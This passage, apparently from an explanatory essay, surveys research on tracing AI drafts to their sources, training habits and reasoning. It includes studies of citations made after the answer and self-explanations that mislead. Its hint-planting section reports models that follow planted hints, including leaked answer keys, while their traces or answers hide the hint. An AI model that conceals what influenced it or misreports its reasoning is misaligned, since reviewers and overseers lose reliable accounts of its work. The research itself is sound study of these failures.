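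Repetition also makes low scores hard to interpret. When a model used a long article to answer that the politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia, no sentence in the article scored above 0.04. When a model summarized a news story, by contrast, the top sentence scored 34. The model may have learned Askin's party in training, or the article may have made it clear in so many places that deleting half the sentences hardly mattered. Deleting the whole article would help distinguish between these explanations.

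The result also depends on which statement the officer chooses. ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the letter in place, including "14 April", so removing the inspection report may barely affect the word "late". The officer has to ask about the date instead.

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores passages without extra runs of the model. As a network computes each new word, it gives every earlier position in the text a weight, called attention, which controls how much information it takes from there. OmniTrace adds up the attention each passage receives while the model writes a sentence. The researchers tested it on questions about documents with text and images. With the model they had used to choose their settings, hiding the passages OmniTrace ranked highest had 95% of the effect of hiding those found by removing each passage in turn. With another model, the figure was about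 a quarter until they adjusted the method using deletion experiments on that model. OmniTrace needs access to the attention weights, so it doesn't work for models that customers can only reach through a provider's interface.

Yan and colleagues also compared the rankings with passages that people had marked as evidence. Over the whole ranking, the deletion methods matched people's choices less closely than a simple search for similar text did, although they better identified which passages affected the answer. A reviewer shown the passages that caused a statement may therefore find some of them irrelevant.

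### Citations that come after the answer

Many systems ask the model to write citations into its draft. The model generates a marker such as "[2]" the same way it generates any other text, so the marker doesn't guarantee that passage 2 led to the sentence. When Yan and colleagues asked a model to cite the part of a recording that each sentence came from, 120 answers contained a time span, and in 32 of those the time span was the example given in the instruction.

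*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model was given the cited document, and the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that happens to contain the same answer. This citation is correct but post-rationalised, meaning the model didn't derive the statement from the cited source. The model could even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. Some software produces post-rationalised citations by design, because it looks for sources only after the answer is finished.

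A correct post-rationalised citation looks exactly like a faithful one, so Wallat and colleagues devised a test. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. The phrase had no useful context there, so a model that cited the document for it was probably matching words. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters built to cite documents. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else.

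In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article was still available.

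Their main improvement is a control, which shows how often the model cites the same document without the planted words. The control rate is zero for a document that the model had not cited for the statement, because the input is unchanged and the model always takes the most probable token. But if the answer already cites the document elsewhere, and the researchers count a citation anywhere in the new answer, the control rate is 100%. After the planting, the model cited such documents in 79% to 90% of cases, which is less often than before, so these rates don't show post-rationalisation. High rates for documents already in use, like the 55% for Command R+, are therefore hard to interpret without a control.

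With relevant but uncited documents, the citation moved to the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three collections of questions based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one citation in seven, though the three together are closer to one in eight. On a fourth collection, based on other web text, the rate was 2.9%.

They also tested three models that other researchers had developed from the original model by reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded the models mainly for correct final answers. None of the three post-rationalised detectably less than the original, and one did so 3.0 percentage points more on the web text. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of about 7 points, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The result makes sense, because the rewards didn't depend on whether the citations were faithful. However,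 the models normally search for documents themselves, and in this test they had to work with five fixed passages.

The test shows that a few matching words can be enough to move a citation, but the figure of one in seven shouldn't be read as the share of all citations that are post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model citing the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words are now there. A model could also pass the test after answering from its training and then looking for a passage that truly supports the answer.

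### Does this matter for checking a fact?

A post-rationalised citation for the grant's upper limit does no harm as long as the policy page contains the figure. If the city later raises the limit and the model keeps writing the old figure, an officer who opens the link every time will catch the error.

Khan and Bhuyan consider post-rationalisation worse than an ordinary error because it defeats the check a careful reader would make. This claim seems too strong. In their experiment, the reader finds the wording in the cited passage because the researchers put it there. In an ordinary file, a careful reader who opens an irrelevant passage will usually see that it doesn't support the statement. A hurried reader may not, especially if the passage contains the right names and numbers.

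Wallat and colleagues make a better argument, that some documents are hard to check. Deciding whether a court judgment supports a sentence can take expertise and time, so a reader may just assume that the model worked from the judgment. If the citation is post-rationalised, that assumption is false. The search for a matching passage may also be one-sided. If the model has already written that the resident missed the deadline, it may cite the paragraph that sets the deadline and not the one that lists the exceptions. The officer would then find a genuine source for the rule and still send an incorrect letter.

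### Following links in medical records

Links from a draft to its source documents can help readers a great deal even if they don't show why the model wrote what it did. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise medical notes, divide each summary into short claims and match every claim to a passage in the note. The reader sees the summary and the note side by side, and moving the mouse over a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage. Because the model adds the links after writing the summary, they don't necessarily show how it arrived at a claim.

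Of the 21 participants, 16 came from a patient and family advisory council, and the median age was 60. Each answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real errors made by GPT-4, and four about summaries that physicians had checked. They had links for half of the questions. Each question had five options, and participants had to select all the correct ones and no others, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

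With faulty summaries, participants answered 70% of the questions correctly with links and 12.5% without. They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9. With checked summaries, they were right 90% of the time with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Links made no significant difference to how confident participants felt, even though they got most of the questions about faulty summaries wrong without them.

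The links helped even where nothing in the note supported the summary. One summary mentioned additional tests to monitor blood pressure, but the link led to a line that described the patient's hypertension as stable and said to continue the current treatment. Similarly, a link from "received on 14 April" might lead to the date on the application form or to the date of the inspection. An officer who read either passage properly would see the mistake. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument about checking.

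Reviewing a draft is harder than the task in this study, though. The questions directed participants to the parts of the summary that mattered, whereas the officer has to decide which statements to check. The links can also be wrong. Physicians examined 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link can make a claim seem better supported than it is. Experts could correct the links in advance, but this took them 10 to 25 minutes for a typical 150-word summary and its 300-word note.

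### What the draft left out

Links attach only to statements in the draft, so they can't reveal that the right of appeal is missing, and ContextCite has no statement to calculate a probability for. Traceable Text partly solves this by letting readers hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary covers. Unhighlighted passages are missing from the summary. But a summary is supposed to leave out much of its source, so the officer would see many unhighlighted paragraphs of the policy and still have to work out which one belonged in the letter.

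Checking the draft with a second language model has a similar problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Companies often use another model, called a judge, to compare the notes with the transcripts.

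To test such judges, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty copy the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50. Eight versions of a judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

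A judge in actual use has no complete copy for comparison, and the results were worse without one. The most sensitive version flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes. Changing the wording, asking for a score instead of a yes or no, and combining eight answers didn't produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues suspect that a model asked "Is anything missing?" has no specific text to examine, as it would when checking a false statement.

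Two methods found some of the omissions, and both replace the open question with a list of specific ones. In the first, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and a third checks whether each fact is in the note. The software flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The other method lists and checks the facts in a single prompt written by an automatic optimisation program. That prompt worked only when the model could reason before answering.

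| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged by mistake | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt finds more, but the separate steps give a reviewer much more useful information. A reviewer can act on "Check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" in a few seconds, but has to reread the whole transcript to act on a low score.

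Just giving an ordinary judge the list of facts helped less. On a subset of the pairs, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.79 when the software required a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging the verdicts also loses most of the information, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average, which was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission.

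Both methods still miss most omissions, and they almost always fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The figures also come from notes in which the researchers had deliberately created the errors. Among notes from commercial scribes, the separate steps flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which an earlier check had not confirmed any error. Some of that 22% may have contained omissions that the earlier check missed. The separate steps were also worse than ordinary judges at spotting added or altered statements, so software that uses them needs another check for those.

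These results concern models, and people may not share their particular difficulty in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

An officer can use the method without AI by checking each letter against a list of what a refusal must contain. The city can write that list once. The method is harder to use when the list depends on the case. The Dartmouth physician replaced the dietary advice with a question about pregnancy, which the patient had never mentioned, so a list of the facts in her message would not have included it.

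## Tracing wording and tone to the model's training

The long apology in the grant letter probably comes mostly from the model's training and has little to do with the resident's file. The same is probably true of much of a draft's form, such as its length, tidy structure and stock phrases, which recur whatever file the model is given.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared how people and models revise the same text. They used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students had made small changes that moved their essays in different directions, while models from all three companies made larger changes that moved the essays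 in the same direction. The models made large changes even when asked for minimal edits.

Particular words vary more from model to model. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had several models write 2,000 pieces each from a collection of story prompts. One model from Google used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. Models from the same family overused similar phrases, but the phrases differed between families. The prompts can't explain these differences, because they came from the same collection for every model.

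### How a preference becomes a habit

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through two further kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. Preference training uses the comparisons between answers described earlier, which sometimes come from other models instead of people. Developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores each response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

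A reward model typically treats the probability that people choose response 1 over response 2 as

1 / (1 + e^−(*W*₁ − *W*₂)),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose a letter with a long apology over an otherwise identical letter 55% of the time. The scores then differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In an idealised form of preference training, the odds that the model writes a long apology become

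new odds = old odds × e^(0.20/*β*),

where *β* controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With *β* = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about 7.4-fold. If 20% of letters had a long apology before, 65% have one afterwards. A preference that the raters themselves might not have noticed has become the model's usual way to end a letter.

Real preference data contain such imbalances. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two responses had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

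The researchers then wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one such feature, and showed them to people and reward models. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases. People liked structure about as much, so the reward models had learned a preference that people actually have. But on jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may do well because raters can't easily show that they are false.

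*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that preference training also greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers. This can happen even if nobody wants long letters, because the score is a single number for the whole response, and a model can raise it through any features that tend to go with high scores.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a developer tracing a model's habit to its source. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

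The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

This didn't yet show that training was responsible. The Nerdy setting added instructions to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, which might have been enough to produce some mentions of goblins. OpenAI therefore looked at reinforcement learning, the part of training in which the model writes responses and receives scores for them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets,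 it tended to give higher scores to the responses containing those words.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses written without them. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

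Training on model-written text could then strengthen the habit. Some responses that scored well for playfulness contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. When developers use such responses for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate its own tic. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

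OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured mentioning creatures and filtered the training data for creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning creatures. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and allowed creatures only where they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

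The explanation is convincing, though OpenAI describes no experiment that retrained a model without the reward to see whether it still mentioned goblins. The responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word itself. Comparing the rewards for responses that differed only in that word would have separated the two effects.

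Users could see the goblins, but no outsider could have carried out this investigation, because it required OpenAI's records of ChatGPT use by personality, the responses and scores from training, and the fine-tuning data.

### Why models overuse "delve" and "nuanced"

Researchers without such data must rely on indirect evidence. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, report that the word "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in summaries of biomedical papers between 2020 and 2024. They found no sign that words like this were common in the kinds of text that models probably learn from. They also asked 201 people in India to compare summaries with and without such words, but the results were inconclusive. Participants tended to dislike summaries with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI.

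In August 2025, the same researchers published a larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), which compared two versions of a small Llama model from Meta. The Base version had learned only to predict text, while the Instruct version had also gone through fine-tuning and preference training. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 summaries written in 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base version's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's. Of the 814 words that the Instruct version used significantly more than the Base version did, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves.

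To find out whether people prefer such words, Juzek and Ward had the Instruct version write hundreds of summaries for each of 50 papers. They discarded summaries with notorious AI words such as "realm". They scored the rest by the overused words they contained, giving more weight to words whose use increased more between the two versions. Each "nuanced" added 8.3 points and each "underscore" added 2.8. They then chose 30 pairs of summaries of similar length, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring summary.

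Researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, because technology companies often hire raters there. Nearly half failed attention checks, rushed or left too many ratings unfinished. The remaining participants gave 4,039 ratings and chose the summary with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave many of them. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between summaries, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0% instead of from 50%, an even split. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

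In pairs where the high-scoring summary contained "nuanced", the word that increased most, participants chose that summary only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI. If so, we can't infer from people recruited in 2025 what raters preferred when developers trained the earlier models.

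The comparison of the two Llama versions is stronger evidence. It shows that "nuanced" became common after the model had learned to predict text. But it can't separate the effects of preference training and supervised fine-tuning, because the Instruct version had gone through both.

### Which part of training?

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a habit appears. The results so far conflict. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how often a model's one-word answer to a question matched the most common answer among models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, the share of matching answers rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning and changed little with later preference training. Part of the rise may reflect the model learning to answer questions at all.

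In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. The construction became more common with supervised fine-tuning in all five model families they examined. It rose again with preference training in the two families that had published a model from that stage, including Tülu 3.

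In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the English phrase "rather than", which is about seven times as common in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. In two collections of human preferences, people were more likely to choose a response that contained the phrase, even after the researchers allowed for response length. Yet Tülu 3 used the phrase no more often in the papers it wrote after preference training than in those it wrote before. Recent commercial models used it in nearly every paper they wrote. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the cause is those models' preference data and training goals, which are private.

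Preference training is therefore a likely cause of many habits, but the fact that people like a phrase isn't enough to show that preference training caused the model to use it. It matters little to the officer which stage of training was responsible, since both happened before the resident applied.

### Matching a draft to the training text

Another way to investigate wording is to search the training text for it. *OLMoTrace* does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

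1. Find the longest stretches of the model's response that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The software multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages that contain each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
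4. Merge overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match those of the request and the response.

For one of the models, the software searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. It is this fast because its index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. The software can therefore look up a phrase as you would look up a word in a dictionary, without reading everything.

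A match doesn't show that a document caused the wording. "We sincerely apologise for any inconvenience" must appear in a vast number of documents, and OLMoTrace would show ten of them. If the developers had left out those ten, the model would almost certainly have learned the phrase anyway. A document can also teach the model a fact without matching its output, because the model can word the fact differently. Someone who searched the training data for the source of ChatGPT's goblins might have found fairy tales, but not the reward for playfulness, because a reward isn't a document.

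Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response or as evidence that it is true. A match is therefore neither a contributive nor a corroborative attribution, but it can help a person look for either. If the sentence about the grant's upper limit matched an old council document word for word, the officer would have good reason to check whether the limit had changed.

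The officer probably can't run this search, because it requires the full training data, which the companies behind most commercial models keep private. A company could run the search on its own model, but the officer would have to rely on the company to do it.

### One apology among many

Even with the developer's data, training usually explains why a phrase is common, but not why it appears in a particular draft. In the invented example, training raised the share of letters with a long apology from 20% to 65%. If training added long apologies but never removed any, 20 of every 65 would have been there anyway, and the letters alone don't show which ones. OpenAI could likewise explain why mentions of goblins became more common, but not whether a particular mention would have appeared without the reward.

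Developers can sometimes trace a very strange output to the model's training; for example, one developer traced an unprompted switch into Russian to faulty training data. An apology at the end of a refusal is too ordinary to trace this way.

The evidence about apologies is also thin. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes how readily chatbots give elaborate apologies, some of which would fit almost any error. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab and Buccella (2025) had 162 people compare three kinds of apology from a chatbot that had made a mistake. They generally preferred apologies with an explanation, although this varied with the person and the mistake. If raters have similar tastes, training may favour fuller apologies, and the habit may have spread from apologies for the chatbot's own mistakes to letters it writes for others. That is a guess, but OpenAI's goblins show that a habit can spread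 this way.

### What the officer can do

The officer can test whether the apology comes from the file, even without knowing anything about rewards. They can first check the city's instructions to the model, which may ask for a warm or sympathetic tone, and then read the endings of, say, 20 recent letters. If late applicants and people refused for other reasons all get the same apology, nothing specific to this resident explains it. If approval letters also apologise, the refusal doesn't explain it either.

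An officer who knows that the apology is a habit won't take it as a sign that the city has made a mistake. A resident might still read it that way, which is a good reason to shorten it. The officer also shouldn't take a tidy layout or a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, because a model can produce both whether or not its facts are right. Vague sentences need particular attention. "Your application did not meet the relevant requirements" sounds official, but it leaves out the date that the officer needs to check.

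The officer can cut the apology from this letter. For later letters, whoever maintains the software can change the instructions to ask for a single sentence of regret. OpenAI used the same kind of remedy when it told Codex to avoid mentioning goblins.

Instructions don't always work. For example, requests for minimal edits still led to large changes. A habit can also return in another form. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol revise its own papers, the model used "rather than" slightly less but "X, not Y" more, up from 1.23 to 1.77 times per 1,000 words in one set of papers. Similarly, a model told to shorten an apology might add a paragraph of sympathy.

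A more reliable solution is to have the software add a fixed closing paragraph after the model finishes. The city can decide once how much regret a refusal should express, and state the right of appeal there too.

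## The model's own account of why it wrote something

The easiest way to find out why a draft contains something is to ask the model. Suppose the officer types "Why did you refuse this grant?" and gets this reply: "The application arrived on 14 April, two weeks after the deadline. I compared the date on the application form with the policy and applied the deadline strictly, so that every applicant gets equal treatment." This explanation is false, though it is clear and sounds responsible. The date on the form is 3 March, and the model took 14 April from the inspection report.

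A self-explanation is a model's account, in words, of why it produced its output. The model writes it after the draft, so it can't have influenced the draft. A reasoning trace comes before the draft and can influence it, so the trace is a better place to look for causes. But the trace may leave out things that affected the draft and include steps that had no effect.

Users can't always see the trace. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 show all of it, while other products show a summary or nothing. Software built on a model, like the city's, may show only the finished letter. The officer can still ask the model why it wrote what it did if the software allows questions.

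### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such replies are not really explanations. The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation of a model's output must reflect the mechanism that produced it, for example by referring to the training data, the parameters or the activations.
2. When someone asks a model to explain its output, the model simply runs again and predicts more text.
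3. During that run, the model has no access to information about how it produced the output.

The model's explanation therefore can't reflect the mechanism that produced the text. Sarkar calls it an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in one request doesn't help, because the explanation is still predicted text, even if the request changes the answer.

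Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases contained it. The lawyer was asking for confirmation rather than an explanation, but made the same mistake of treating a second output of the model as evidence about the first.

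The first premise is too strict. By Lewis's standard, an explanation only has to give some information about an event's causal history. "The date came from the inspection report" gives such information without mentioning activations. Sarkar grants that people explain each other's behaviour well without neurology.

The second premise is correct, but less damaging than it looks. The new run has the file and the letter as input, so the model can look for a likely cause just as a colleague of the officer could, and it may well find the right one. Its explanation would then be a good guess rather than an introspective report, but it would still be useful.

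The third premise isn't quite right, because a model continuing a conversation works from more than the words of the letter. Through attention, it also draws on intermediate results from every earlier position in the text. If the software has kept the conversation intact, these are the same numbers that the network computed while writing the letter. So the model has some information about how it produced the letter, but experiments are needed to find out whether it uses that information when someone asks "why".

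### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them. If models have similar access, a model should be able to describe itself better than another model can from the same evidence.

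In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), researchers asked Google's Gemini to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Gemini usually replied that it had no such setting, and some replies confused it with body temperature. It seemed to do better when it first wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged from that sentence whether the temperature was high or low.

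In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this isn't introspection. A patient who reads a thermometer can report a fever, but so can anyone else in the room. They count a model as introspecting only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same computation or less.

Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote factual, ordinary or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second experiment, they were no better at judging the temperature behind their own sentences than behind another model's, and neither judgment beat guessing.

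This is good evidence that a model can produce a confident report about itself based only on the text in front of it. It is weaker evidence against privileged access in general, because temperature is a setting of the sampler, not the network. At most, the network could detect words in the text to which it had assigned low probability.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked about things that do happen in the network. In the experiment closest to the officer's question, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether it changed Qwen3-8B's answer. They then trained models to predict how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen predicted its own behaviour exactly in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's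 behaviour exactly in 58.1%.

Without this training, Qwen scored only 8.9%. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed. When an officer asks an ordinary model to explain itself, the explanation is probably closer to those of the untrained Qwen.

The advantage after training may also come from a model's similarity to the model it describes, not from looking inward. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, models learned to describe what patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations stood for. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70.3, but Llama-3-8B, an older relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets earlier results of this kind as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict other models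 because they have the same learned concepts as their target, not that they observe their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises another possibility, that training gives a model stored facts about itself, which it recalls like any other fact.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The researchers started from real conversations between users and chatbots, and trained two models to predict whether a change to the user's request would change the response. Each model trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. After training on the other's data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

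In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for ordinary self-explanations. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different patient. Seeing the explanation reduced their errors by 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

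But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would follow the principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

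Sarkar's "cannot" is therefore too strong. Self-explanations contain some information about how a model behaves, at least for yes-or-no questions. But the officer can't tell the misleading ones from the others by reading them. GPT-5.2's principle would have seemed sensible to anyone who hadn't seen the second case.

### Planting a hint

Researchers often test reasoning traces by giving the model a reason to change its answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

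1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert believes the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, assume that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Young could analyse 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge it.

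These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the main results, a language model judged whether the reasoning in the trace depended on the hint. Young also tried a method that first searched the trace for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and used a panel of models only when the search found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
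|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A trace can mention the professor and then give unrelated reasons for choosing the professor's answer. The phrase search counts that as faithful, but the judge may not. The choice of method also affects how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the twelve under the phrase search and seventh under the judge. An earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in the newer one. Young suggests that the newer study's more explicit hints explain part of the difference.

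Both methods also rely on step 3. Young ran each question once with each hint, and almost any added text can change a model's answer. When a model changes its answer for some other reason, it will sometimes give the hinted answer by chance. The test then counts the model as concealing a hint it never used.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the trace with the answer that the user sees, using nearly the same cases. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer. Another 32.4% had them in both, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 93% of the traces contained such words, but none of its 819 answers did.

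The search words were crude, since words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent" can easily turn up by accident in a trace of thousands of words. Still, the gap is large enough to matter to a reviewer who sees only the final text. For example, if the grant file contains an email from a manager who thinks the city should refuse the application, the trace might mention the email while the letter mentions only the deadline.

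Planted hints can only reveal failures that researchers thought to look for. *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath) uses a more general test. The researchers have the model write other inputs that fit the same explanation and check whether it gives the same output for them. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out something that matters. The models' explanations fell short on this test, and larger and more capable models did no better.

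The reply about the grant might well pass this test, though. If the model refuses nearly every application that really is late, "it arrived after the deadline" predicts its decisions well. The test wouldn't reveal that the reply is wrong about where the date came from.

### Altering the trace

A reasoning trace can include everything relevant and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for an effect by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and altered one step of the reasoning, for example by changing a 2 to a 7 or inserting a confident false claim. They then deleted everything after that step and let the model continue.

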